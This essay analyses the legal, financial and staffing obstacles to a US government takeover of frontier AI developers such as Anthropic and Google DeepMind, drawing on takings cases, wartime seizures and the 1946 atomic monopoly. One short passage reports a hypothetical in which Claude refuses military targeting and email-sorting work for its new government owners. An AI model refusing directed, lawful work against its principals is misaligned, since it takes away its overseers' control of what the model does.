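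Congress could use the same method on AI. It could require developers to give the government a copy of the weights in exchange for a license for new frontier models, and state in the law how the government may use that copy. It is uncertain whether this would work. In the raisin case, the Court said that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could withhold until growers gave up their property. It distinguished raisins from pesticides, which are dangerous, so judges would have to decide whether a language model is more like raisins or pesticides.

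By Musser's count, a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets only once, in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand, by relative amount, and planned to publish the lists where that might protect health. The companies had guarded their recipes so closely that they had suppliers disguise the packages. They won two to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One applied the total-loss rule because publishing a secret destroys it. The other thought that rule applied only to land and relied on the three Penn Central factors. Musser adds that the law was struck down partly because it gave the companies no way to claim compensation, whereas the pesticide law had an arbitration system.

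Some scholars think the courts were wrong to treat trade secrets as constitutional property. Amy Kapczynski argues that trade secret law was once about fair competition, and that treating secrets as constitutional property lets companies resist basic disclosure rules. AI developers have so far had little success with the property argument. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend a California law that makes developers describe their training data in general terms, because Elon Musk's xAI had not shown that the law threatened any actual secret. xAI has appealed.

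The price of a copy of a model would depend on what the government did with it. If an intelligence agency used the model internally and kept the weights secure, the developer could still sell to everyone else, and its loss might be close to an ordinary license fee. If the government gave the weights to a competitor or published them, it would owe the full value of the trade secret. Even that could be less than expected, because trade secret law doesn't protect against rivals who reach the same result independently, and a frontier model loses much of its lead within months. Weights that a developer has already published are no longer secret, so the government would owe nothing for them as a trade secret.

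### Temporary control and emergencies

Wartime governments have often taken over businesses temporarily, and the Supreme Court has usually made them pay. In 1943 the government took possession of coal mines where miners were on strike or about to be. Its control was largely formal, and the Pewee Coal Company kept running its own mine. The company still recovered about $2,200 for a wage increase the government had made it pay. The sum was small because the government owed only for losses its own control had caused.

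The Army's takeover of the Kimball Laundry in Omaha is a better guide to what an AI developer might claim. From 1942 to 1946 the laundry washed clothes for soldiers and had to turn away its regular customers. The Army offered rent for the building and machines. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the government also owed for the damage to the customer routes, because the company could not serve those customers anywhere else in the meantime. If the government commandeered a developer's computing for a year of military work, most of the developer's business customers would go to a rival and might not come back. Under the *Kimball* rule, the government would have to compensate the developer for that loss too.

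The government has a stronger case for not paying when it destroys property in immediate danger. As Japanese forces approached Manila in December 1941, the Army blew up the oil companies' storage terminals. It paid for the fuel but refused to pay for the terminals, and the Supreme Court upheld that refusal in 1952. The same rule might cover erasing a model's weights minutes before foreign hackers could copy them. It probably would not cover actions justified only by a general race with China, because judges have limited the exception to much more immediate dangers.

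### Value that the government's own demand creates

The government's own demand can raise the price of the property it is taking. In 1942 it requisitioned so many tugboats that the market price of the remaining ones rose sharply, and one owner asked for the higher price. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Cors* (1949) that the government need not pay for an increase in value caused by its own special need. But it must pay a price that reflects other buyers' demand. When the Navy requisitioned coal after the First World War, a mining company was entitled to the high price that foreign buyers were offering.

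This rule would have mattered a lot for atomic property such as Eldorado's uranium, which had few buyers before the Allies wanted it. It would save the government little on AI developers, because their value comes mostly from private customers and from investors who expect more customers. A court might deduct any jump in share price that followed rumors of a government buyout, and perhaps some of the value of contracts that exist only because of an emergency.

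The principle also protects owners. When the state takes land for a project, courts ignore any fall in value that the project caused. If Congress banned private frontier models in March and bought the companies at a reduced price in June, the shareholders would have a good case that the two laws were one plan and that they were owed the February price.

### Whether a 50% stock tax is a taking

Under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the government would collect half of each company's stock as a tax and pay no compensation. Ilya Somin, writing for The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that this would still be a taking, just as taking half of someone's house would be. The Supreme Court has applied the Takings Clause to much smaller intrusions, including a cable television box that a New York landlord had to allow on the roof. If calling a seizure a tax were enough to avoid compensation, Somin says, the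 government could take any home by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land. He accepts that the line between taxes and takings can be unclear, but thinks this case is clear because Sanders wants control of the companies as well as money.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the two law professors whose work inspired the bill, point out in *Sharing the Algorithm* that taxation is the only power that lets the government claim private property without paying for it, provided it spends the proceeds on the general welfare. They also say the tax would not confiscate anyone's shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that under the bill, a company with 100 shares would create 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, which would then represent half of the company.

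*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, relies mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). Maryland's oyster beds were running out, and the best remedy was to put empty shells back on them, so the state required oyster packers to hand over 10% of their shells each season, or the same value in money if the state preferred. A packer argued that this was a taking. The Court disagreed, reasoning that Maryland could have charged a tax of that size in cash, and that to a packer the shells were just something to sell. The paper applies the same reasoning to corporate stock.

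The oyster case helps less than they suggest. The Court remarked that the shells were not worth much and that the packers would benefit from healthier oyster beds. It also treated shells and cash as interchangeable, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge is the biggest hurdle for their own tax. Publicly traded stock is easy to sell, but the government would want it for the votes and board seats, which cash would not provide. According to the American Action Forum, the fund's directors would have to pursue public goals even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envision a controlling stake when they first proposed the tax.

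The government also could not avoid paying by diluting existing shareholders. Companies often issue new shares, but they normally get money for them, so the old shareholders own a smaller part of a richer company. Under the bill, the company would receive nothing, and someone who owned 1% of it would then own 0.5% of the same business.

Opponents could also object that the levy is a "direct tax". The Constitution requires any direct tax other than an income tax to be divided among the states by population. That would be absurd for a tax on AI stock, since Mississippi would owe its full share with hardly any AI companies to collect it from. The bill calls the levy an excise on AI activity, which would avoid the problem. *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* supports that approach, arguing that the Supreme Court's cases favor reading "excise" broadly and "direct tax" narrowly.

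The Supreme Court has never ruled on a tax payable in a company's own shares. A small levy that companies could choose to pay in cash would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. If the levy were 50% and came with board seats, Somin's view would be much more likely to win. Judges could then strike the tax down or require the government to pay for the stock. They might well strike it down, since Congress would plainly not have meant to spend the money.

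### The price of half of Anthropic

Anthropic's listing makes it possible to estimate the cost. The company sold shares at $83 in November 2026. They rose 17% on the first day, to about $97, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Dividing that valuation by the share price gives about 18 billion shares. On 4 December, Fortune put the price at about 45% above the offer, or about $120.

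| Price per share | Whole company | Half |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $1.5 trillion | $750 billion |
| $97 (first-day close) | $1.75 trillion | $875 billion |
| $120 (4 December) | $2.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

The federal government spends a little over $7 trillion a year, so buying half of Anthropic would take about 15% of a year's budget, roughly as much as the country spends on defense. It would also cost about thirty times as much as the whole Manhattan Project in today's dollars, whereas the 1947 transfer required no purchase.

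Congress could borrow the $1.1 trillion. At 4% interest, that would cost about $44 billion a year, and the shares might bring in no cash to cover it. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, notes that AI companies do not usually pay dividends, so a public fund would have to sell stock to raise money and would gradually lose its stake. He prefers a "golden share", a single share with special rights such as a veto over major decisions. That should be far cheaper than buying half the company. If Congress imposed one, though, the owners could claim compensation for the loss of control, and there is no market price for a veto.

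The price would depend as much on the date as on the method. The cost of half the company rose by about $200 billion between the first day of trading and 4 December. The government might pay a fraction of today's price if it waited for a crash, but if it acted after a breakthrough, it would have to pay for the value the breakthrough added. The estimate is rough because it leaves out employees' stock options and other rights to future shares. OpenAI has no listed shares, so a court would have to rely on private funding rounds and opposing experts to value it.

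### Google DeepMind

A government could not buy Google DeepMind in this way, because DeepMind has no traded shares of its own. To control the laboratory, the government would have to buy a majority of Alphabet, including its search engine, YouTube and a large cloud business, or make Alphabet give up the laboratory separately.

The second option requires someone to decide which parts of a company belong to the AI laboratory. Sanders's bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, the AI company could not own or lend to a non-AI business, and the two could not share directors or officers. Google's AI models run on chips that Google designs, in data centers that also serve its search engine, and the search engine now uses the models to write answers. Each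 of these would have to go to one company or the other, and contracts would have to replace the internal arrangements between them.

Nobody knows what the separated company would be worth. DeepMind has earned most of its income by working for the rest of Alphabet, at prices that Alphabet sets. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that a parent company could manipulate the value of such a unit, because no outside shareholders would be watching. In a taking, Alphabet would have an incentive to make the unit look valuable. It could also claim compensation for the harm to its remaining business. Courts award this when the state takes part of a property and makes the rest less useful, and a search company that lost its AI models would have a similar complaint.

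DeepMind's location in London adds another obstacle. The US government could order Alphabet, an American company, to transfer its shares in DeepMind. But Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 lets ministers block changes of control over AI companies, and they might not want the US government to own the country's leading AI laboratory.

### What foreign investors could claim

Foreign shareholders have much the same constitutional rights as American ones, at least in peacetime. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that a Russian shipping company was entitled to just compensation for two unfinished ships the US government had requisitioned. If Congress paid everyone the full market price, foreign owners would have little more to claim.

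Investment treaties would matter if the government paid less than fair market value or called the seizure a tax. The United States has investment agreements with several dozen countries. They generally allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with prompt payment of fair market value. Most also let an investor take the government to international arbitration instead of an American court. GIC, a Singaporean state fund that helped lead Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, could probably bring a claim under the US free trade agreement with Singapore. Many other large investors, including the Gulf funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar, have no such agreement. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders, would have to rely on a 1953 treaty with Japan that promises just compensation but leaves it to the Japanese government to bring the case.

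Even GIC would face two barriers. Under the Singapore agreement, an investor who claims that a tax is an expropriation must first ask both countries' tax officials, and cannot take that claim to arbitration if they agree that it isn't one. The agreement also exempts measures that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security. It is unsettled whether such a clause excuses a government from paying. In 2011, India canceled a satellite contract, partly to keep radio frequencies for its armed forces. One tribunal accepted the security defense for 60% of the frequencies, but another, hearing a German investor's claim over the same contract, rejected it. The wording of those treaties gave India less freedom than the Singapore agreement gives the United States.

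## Whether an AI developer would keep working after a takeover

Once the government had paid, it would own the weights, the offices and the contracts, but it could not force researchers to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor, so a researcher who disliked the new owner could resign. An AI developer also rents most of its chips and earns much of its money abroad. If enough researchers or customers left, the company could stop doing the work the government had taken it over for.

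### Staff

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that "talent is one of our most important advantages" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). It pays its employees largely in shares. In the first half of 2026 it recorded $2.2 billion of share-based pay for about 5,300 people (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). That averages about $415,000 each for six months, though some employees surely get far more than others.

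A full buyout would turn the shares that employees already owned into cash, and those with the largest holdings would have the least financial reason to keep working. The government would also have to replace the shares that employees had not yet earned. Ordinary federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year. A private contractor could pay more, and the expense, $4.4 billion a year, would be small next to a purchase price of $2.2 trillion. But members of Congress would have to defend paying some researchers many times what the president earns.

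The government may be able to take control of Anthropic much more cheaply by seizing only two special shares, as described in Porcaro (2026), *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* One share lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. Neither has any claim on the company's profits, so the compensation might be far below the company's market value. Employees would keep their ordinary shares, but the share price would probably fall, which would reduce their pay. Porcaro admits that "engineers could flee".

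Legal control of an AI developer can be worth little if its employees are willing to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its full authority to fire Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board took Altman back. Employees would find it harder to make a government back down than a nonprofit board. OpenAI's employees were also able to make their threat because they could move together to a company with plenty of chips. If the government took over every American developer at once, employees who quit would have to go abroad or leave the field.

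People also threaten to quit more often than they quit. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse anyway, so the protest succeeded mostly through employees who stayed.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical worker at a frontier developer, writing as jhallard, expects some departures and slower work rather than a walkout. In a hypothetical scenario, the government forces Anthropic to retrain a model, and three or four senior people leave over a month, so the company has to reorganize its teams. Those who stay work fewer late nights and write more memos to protect themselves, and the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Officials don't notice because they have no way of knowing how fast the work would otherwise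 have gone.

This is a guess by someone who knows the workplace, but two of its premises are plausible. Many leading researchers are already worth tens of millions of dollars, so they can choose whom they work for. It is also hard to build a good team by hiring people one at a time. Meta hired star researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions, yet by early 2026 it had not rejoined the leaders.

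The government has held on to technical workers before. During the Second World War, the War Manpower Commission stopped employers from hiring people away from essential war jobs without a release, and the Army drafted young scientists and technicians and posted them to Los Alamos. Congress could pass similar laws in a grave enough emergency. They would keep people in their jobs, which may be enough to run a uranium plant but is less likely to be enough for research that depends on new ideas.

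### Foreign researchers and security clearance

None of the leading developers publishes the share of its researchers who are foreign nationals, so the available figures are indirect. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those who worked at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and many of these researchers have probably become citizens since.

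Lawfare reports that about 70% of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, seven of them from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

Security clearance would therefore be one of the most disruptive parts of a takeover. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can get one, not permanent residents, and the investigation can take many months. If the government classified the training of new models, it would shut out much of the staff on the first day, including people who had designed the methods. It could keep them on unclassified work, but cleared and uncleared staff couldn't talk freely about what they had learned.

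The Manhattan Project handled this by making exceptions. It gave crucial jobs to refugees from Europe, some of whom became citizens only during the war, and it admitted a team from Britain. One member of that team, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A government that took over an AI developer could make similar exceptions, at a similar risk. Exceptions for researchers born in China would be the most useful and the hardest to get past Congress.

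Still, of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who had studied in China and worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 remained at American institutions in late 2025, despite years of visa delays, airport searches and failed spying prosecutions. Only ten had moved to Chinese institutions. Ordinary hostility evidently will not make most of them leave, but a rule that ended their work might. Even a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, now among China's leading developers.

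Immigration law also ties some people to their jobs. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main kind for skilled employees, generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor after leaving a job. After a takeover, the government would both own the company and decide on the visa. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that officials who dislike its politics might take immigration measures against its staff or treat it unfavorably over security clearances. Such threats might keep current employees in place for a while, but they would also give the next generation a reason to work elsewhere. That generation is already harder to attract, since by 2022 nearly half of the NeurIPS authors had studied in China, and more of them were staying there.

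### Rented computing

Computing is the easiest of these dependencies for a government to manage. In September 2026, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on it with six partners over a decade (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). The largest sums were about $161 billion for leased equipment tied to the chip company Broadcom, $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. For about 80% of the total, Anthropic either could not cancel or would have to pay whether or not it used the machines. The commitments had grown to about $900 billion by the time Anthropic listed its shares in November.

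A supplier with a contract like that has a strong incentive to keep the machines running, whoever owns the AI developer. It might try to renegotiate when the developer changed hands, and the government could respond by giving its own orders priority under the Defense Production Act. But the government would still need the suppliers, because Anthropic says it has "limited experience" in managing large data center projects, and federal agencies have never run anything as big.

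The suppliers' other interests could cause more trouble. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and resell its models, but they also compete with it. After a takeover, they would no longer own part of Anthropic or profit from its success, and they would be supplying a state-owned rival. They would still have to deliver the chips they had promised, but they might stop helping to sell the models. About 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 came through distribution partners such as these two, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026).

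The bills would also be due even if customers left. If Anthropic uses less of Google's computing than it promised to use, it still owes Google the difference.

### Customers and revenue abroad

Eastmoney reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. The foreign share of consumer use is much higher. In September 2025 the company said it was nearly 80% for Claude (Malay Mail, 2025). Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract, and two of them together supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

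In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and made an operating profit of just under $1 billion. If a third of that revenue still came from abroad, losing all the foreign revenue would cost the company nearly $4 billion a quarter. Some costs would fall too, but the computing commitments would not, so the company would probably go from a profit to a large loss.

The government could afford this. The loss would be about $12 billion a year before any cost savings, and a buyer of the whole company would acquire Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, which totaled about $132 billion in mid-2026. After that, the developer would depend on Congress for money every year. The wartime bomb project managed well enough that way, but it never had to compete with companies raising tens of billions from investors.

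Foreign customers may not all leave. Most kept using American cloud services after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies, although many analysts had expected them to leave. They stayed because the services were good and moving was expensive. But switching AI models is usually much easier, and a French ministry or an Indian bank would object more strongly to a supplier that the US government owned. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that Anthropic, even as a private company, warned in its prospectus that government attitudes might hurt its relations with customers. The Cairo Review expects each increase in Washington's power over model releases to make open-source models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive.

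Losing customers would also affect the research. Users show a developer where its models fail, and jhallard describes their requests and corrections as training material for the next version. A state developer that served only the armed forces would learn a lot about military needs but much less about other uses. That may be acceptable if the government wants a few military tools, but a general-purpose model improves when people use it for many kinds of work.

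### Why the company could not move abroad

A developer that saw a takeover coming might try to leave the country first. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by an AI safety research organization, argues that the president could stop it without asking Congress. To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and the government has a hold on most of them:

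- Export controls cover advanced chips, and taking them out of the country counts as exporting them even if nobody sells them.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad.
- Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would need millions. Nobody could hide that, or the departure of hundreds of employees.
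- A company that abandoned its American chips would struggle to replace them, because chipmakers everywhere rely on American equipment and software. It would also lose American investors and any bank that wants to do business in the United States.

Most of this is convincing. The weakest part is about the model weights. The emergency powers act has an exception for "informational materials", which helped TikTok block a ban in court in 2020, and a company might argue that a file of numbers qualifies. But export controls would give the government a second way to stop the transfer, and it has already used them on Anthropic's models. Executives who relied on the untested "informational materials" argument to transfer the weights would risk prison.

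Redwood Research also points out that stopping a company from leaving is much easier than nationalizing it. A president could therefore block a developer's departure long before Congress agreed to buy it, and the developer could not bargain by threatening to leave.

None of this stops individual employees from leaving. Redwood Research accepts that they could take their own money with them, but doubts that their knowledge would be enough to compete with the American companies. That seems right for the first year or two, but less certain over a longer period. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI without any model weights and built one of its main rivals within a few years, though with American money and chips. A group that left for Paris or Singapore would have the same knowledge but much less money and far fewer chips.

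Google DeepMind is an exception to this analysis because its headquarters and many of its researchers are already outside the United States. An American takeover would need no export ban to keep them from moving, and no American visa or clearance rule would stop them from resigning and taking another job nearby. But British courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, so a London researcher might have to wait a few months before joining a competitor.

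### AI that does the research

All this assumes that a developer needs its researchers. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Its revenue per employee rose by about 371% in a year, though soaring demand explains some of that.

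This changes whom a government has to keep. jhallard argues that a company with 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under pressure, whereas one with 15 executives overseeing automated research looks more like an arms maker, which officials have decades of practice dealing with. Executives respond to board votes, subpoenas and dismissal. A government might therefore wait until the staff mattered less, then take control with little disruption.

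Automation would also weaken the position of researchers who left. If most of the research happens on a developer's own chips, using its best unreleased model, anyone who quits loses access to the main tools. The state would then keep more of what makes the company productive than it could have in 2024.

Automating research may not end the dependence on staff. Anthropic described talent as one of its main advantages in the same document that set out its plan to automate research. When fewer people do the essential work, each of them matters more, and jhallard allows that the last 50 might keep enormous leverage indefinitely. Someone must also decide what the automated research is for and notice when it goes wrong, and a government that had lost the people who do this would depend on work it could not check.

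A model can also refuse to cooperate. In jhallard's scenario, Claude won't help with weapons targeting or sorting intercepted email because training built those refusals into its weights. Officials who own the weights still need someone who can retrain the model without damaging its other abilities. Current developers employ such people, but jhallard expects the alignment researchers among them to resign first.

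So automation probably makes a takeover more workable each year, because fewer people need to cooperate. But as of late 2026, a government that took over a developer would still need most of its senior technical staff. It would also need more chips than before, because automated researchers run on them.

### Three earlier takeovers

Past government takeovers of technologies that private firms built give some evidence of what happens to the work afterward. The United States took over railroads, telephones and radio during the First World War, Britain took over its first jet engine company in 1944, and France nationalized much of its industry in 1982.

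| What the state took | Legal instrument | Price | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads | Presidential proclamation under a 1916 army funding law | About $900 million a year in rent | Back to the owners in March 1920 |
| US telephones and telegraphs | Joint resolution of Congress and proclamation, July 1918 | Payments covering interest and usual dividends | Back to the owners in July 1919 |
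| US radio stations | Executive order under the Radio Act of 1912 | About $3 million for the stations and patents the Navy bought | Back to private hands by March 1920 |
| Power Jets (Britain) | Negotiated purchase, 1944 | £135,500 | State research body from 1946, whose successor the government sold from 2003 |
| Five French industrial groups | Act of Parliament, February 1982 | Roughly 40 billion francs in bonds, including the banks taken with them | Sales from 1986 onward |

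#### Railroads, telephones and radio

By December 1917, freight cars were piling up outside the Atlantic ports, and rival railroads were not sharing track and equipment well enough to clear them. President Wilson put the railroads under William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary. The owners kept legal title and received rent equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. McAdoo ran the lines mostly through experienced railroad officers, who now reported to the federal government.

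The trains kept running, and the workers liked the arrangement. McAdoo raised their wages, and in 1919 the unions campaigned for the government to buy the railroads. His engineers also designed standard locomotives. Builders made more than 1,800 of them, and some railroads kept ordering copies after the war. But rates didn't keep up with costs, and the Treasury lost more than $1 billion in a little over two years. Congress passed the Transportation Act of 1920, which kept the railroads private under closer regulation.

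Telephones changed less. The Post Office took formal control in August 1918, but AT&T, which ran most of the system, kept its managers and received a guaranteed income. That year its engineers began using a new system between Baltimore and Pittsburgh that carried several calls at once over a single pair of wires. They had been working on it before the takeover, so state control contributed little to it and evidently did little harm. The main dispute was over pay. In April 1919 telephone operators in New England, most of them young women, struck for six days after postal officials failed to deal with their wage demands, and they won a raise. The government returned the telephones to private control that summer.

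In radio the state went further and came closer to a permanent monopoly. The Navy took over the commercial stations it wanted in April 1917 and closed others. It later bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and patents for $1.6 million, and most of American Marconi's ship and coastal stations for $1.45 million. It also promised to protect manufacturers against patent lawsuits. Until then, several companies had each owned patents that the others needed, so none could legally build the best equipment. Once protected, they made vacuum tubes in large numbers for the armed forces.

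Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, asked Congress to make the Navy's control permanent. Companies and amateur radio operators objected, and the bill died early in 1919. The patent problem returned after the war. The Navy urged General Electric not to sell its best transmitter to the British Marconi company, and General Electric then bought out American Marconi and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. Most of American Marconi's staff moved to the new company. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the Navy and the Justice Department with making General Electric, Westinghouse and Marconi pool their patents, which led to RCA, but the Navy relied more on persuasion than that suggests. The Navy got what it most wanted, an American-owned radio industry, without government ownership.

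#### Power Jets

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930 and founded Power Jets in 1936 with a little private money. The Air Ministry came to pay for nearly all the work and passed Whittle's designs to larger firms that could manufacture engines. By 1943 Rolls-Royce was turning his engine into a production model. Whittle thought private companies were about to profit from what he and the taxpayer had developed, and proposed that the government nationalize all jet engine work.

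Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, nationalized only Power Jets. He bought the company from its shareholders for £135,500, and they could not realistically refuse because it had no real customer except his ministry. Whittle gave up his own shares, and the government awarded him £100,000 in 1948.

The engineers at Power Jets stayed at first when the state took over the company. Then the established engine makers complained about competing with a state-owned company, and in 1946 the government turned Power Jets into a research establishment that would not build engines of its own. Whittle resigned that January, and many of his senior engineers followed. They had stayed through nearly two years of state ownership and left when they could no longer do the work they had come to do.

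British jet technology did well anyway. Rolls-Royce supplied the engines for the Meteor fighter, which entered service in 1944 and set a world speed record the following year. The government had broken up the team that started the field, but other companies already had the team's knowledge.

#### France

François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981 on a promise to nationalize major companies. The law of February 1982 covered five industrial groups: CGE and Thomson in electrical goods and electronics, Rhône-Poulenc and Pechiney in chemicals and metals, and Saint-Gobain in glass. The Constitutional Council had rejected an earlier version because it paid shareholders too little. Under the final law, shareholders received government-backed bonds worth the highest monthly average share price from the six months before the election campaign, plus 14% for inflation.

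Roger Fauroux stayed on as head of Saint-Gobain. Jean Gandois remained head of Rhône-Poulenc for a few months, then resigned after disagreeing with the government. Thomson and Pechiney got new heads. There was no comparable turnover among the engineers, who had few other places to work because the state now owned most of the large electronics employers in France.

The technical record is mixed. The state owned both Thomson and CGE, and in 1983 it had Thomson transfer its telephone equipment business to CGE. CGE later bought the European telephone business of the American company ITT and, under the name Alcatel, became one of the world's largest suppliers of telephone equipment. Thomson bought RCA's television business in 1987, so the French state came to own part of a company that the US Navy had helped create. The government had also taken control of the computer maker Bull, which fell behind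 American competitors and needed repeated rescues.

A conservative government sold the first of the nationalized companies, Saint-Gobain, in 1986. CGE followed in 1987 and Rhône-Poulenc in 1993. Thomson took longer. In 1996 the government tried to sell its consumer electronics arm to the Korean company Daewoo for one franc, but had to drop the plan after a public outcry. The state still owns about a quarter of Thales, which grew out of Thomson's defense business.

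### How far the old cases apply to AI

These takeovers suggest that a technical organization can keep working after the state acquires it. In every case the work continued the next day, usually under many of the same people. Governments that left managers alone had little trouble, and the worst loss of staff, at Power Jets, came from a decision about the company's purpose. A government that bought an AI developer and then banned it from releasing models might repeat that mistake and lose staff, even if it paid them well.

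The cases can't show whether the technology would have advanced faster in private hands. We don't know how AT&T would have done without the Post Office takeover in 1918, and Bull might have lost to its American competitors under any owner. Three countries are too few to say how often such takeovers succeed, especially since two of them acted in wartime, when people put up with more.

Most of the companies also had advantages that an AI developer lacks. A passenger in Ohio couldn't switch to a foreign railroad, and a telephone engineer who quit AT&T had no other national network to join. The companies' main assets were tracks and wires, which stayed where they were. AI customers can change suppliers in an afternoon, and a researcher in California can change employers nearly as fast.

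Power Jets is the closest match to an AI developer, because it was a small team whose value lay mostly in what its members knew. Its breakup did Britain little harm only because Rolls-Royce and others already had the designs. If the US government took over one AI developer and the best people left, they could continue the work at a competitor, but taking over every developer would remove that fallback.

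## Whether a state monopoly could exclude everyone else

A state can own a frontier AI project without being the only one that has the technology. Britain owned Power Jets, but others had copies of its designs. A US government that bought every American developer would be in a similar position unless it could also stop other people from training, copying or importing models as good as its own. People who want a monopoly because AI is dangerous need that power even more than they need ownership, since it matters much less who owns the original model if anyone can download an equally dangerous one.

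### What kept others out in 1946

Fissile material was the biggest obstacle to building a bomb. Each one needed several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and making either took a plant on the scale of Hanford or Oak Ridge. No company had a reason to build such a plant for itself. Uranium ore also seemed scarce, and in 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy it up around the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan District, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore.

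Congress closed some ways around the monopoly. The 1946 Act banned unauthorized imports and exports of fissionable material and made it illegal to take part, even indirectly, in producing it outside the United States. A company also needed a license to manufacture equipment for producing the material, unless the equipment was for research.

The law's secrecy rules went further than any before them. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the bill's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but nobody could find a workable way to separate the two. Congress therefore restricted nearly all of both. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official decides it should be, but atomic information was "born classified", meaning that the restrictions applied from the moment someone thought of it. Quist points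 out that someone without a clearance could make a discovery and then have no right to possess it.

Within the United States these controls worked well for decades. In March 1950 the AEC objected to parts of a Scientific American article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop private research on the gas centrifuge, which can enrich uranium in a much smaller plant, and all four complied. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but there are no widely publicized reports of anyone other than a state having one, as Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal limits on AI regulation.

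### The bombs that secrecy did not prevent

The controls did much worse against foreign governments. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth report, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. According to the Nuclear Museum, it described the work at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of the bomb. An article from the IAEA says the people responsible for secrecy had wanted a report too, because they thought one approved account would show everyone what they could talk about and make the rest easier to protect. The Soviets quickly translated it. The second American edition dropped a sentence about an effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors, but the Soviets had compared the editions closely and kept the sentence in the Russian text.

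Soviet physicists learned from the Smyth report which methods had worked, and Klaus Fuchs gave them the design of the plutonium bomb, but they had also been working on the problem themselves. According to Time, a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, found that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as the American effort. The study's two researchers got most of this from Russian scientific journals in the Library of Congress.

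On 24 August 1949 the CIA repeated its forecast that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and five days later the Soviet Union tested one. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, so perfect secrecy might have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. A real shortage of uranium would have delayed the Soviets longer, but they found ore in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

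Britain had helped to build the American bomb, but the 1946 Act cut it off from further information. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, relying partly on what British scientists had learned at Los Alamos, and it tested one in October 1952. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its weapons.

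### How close the open models are

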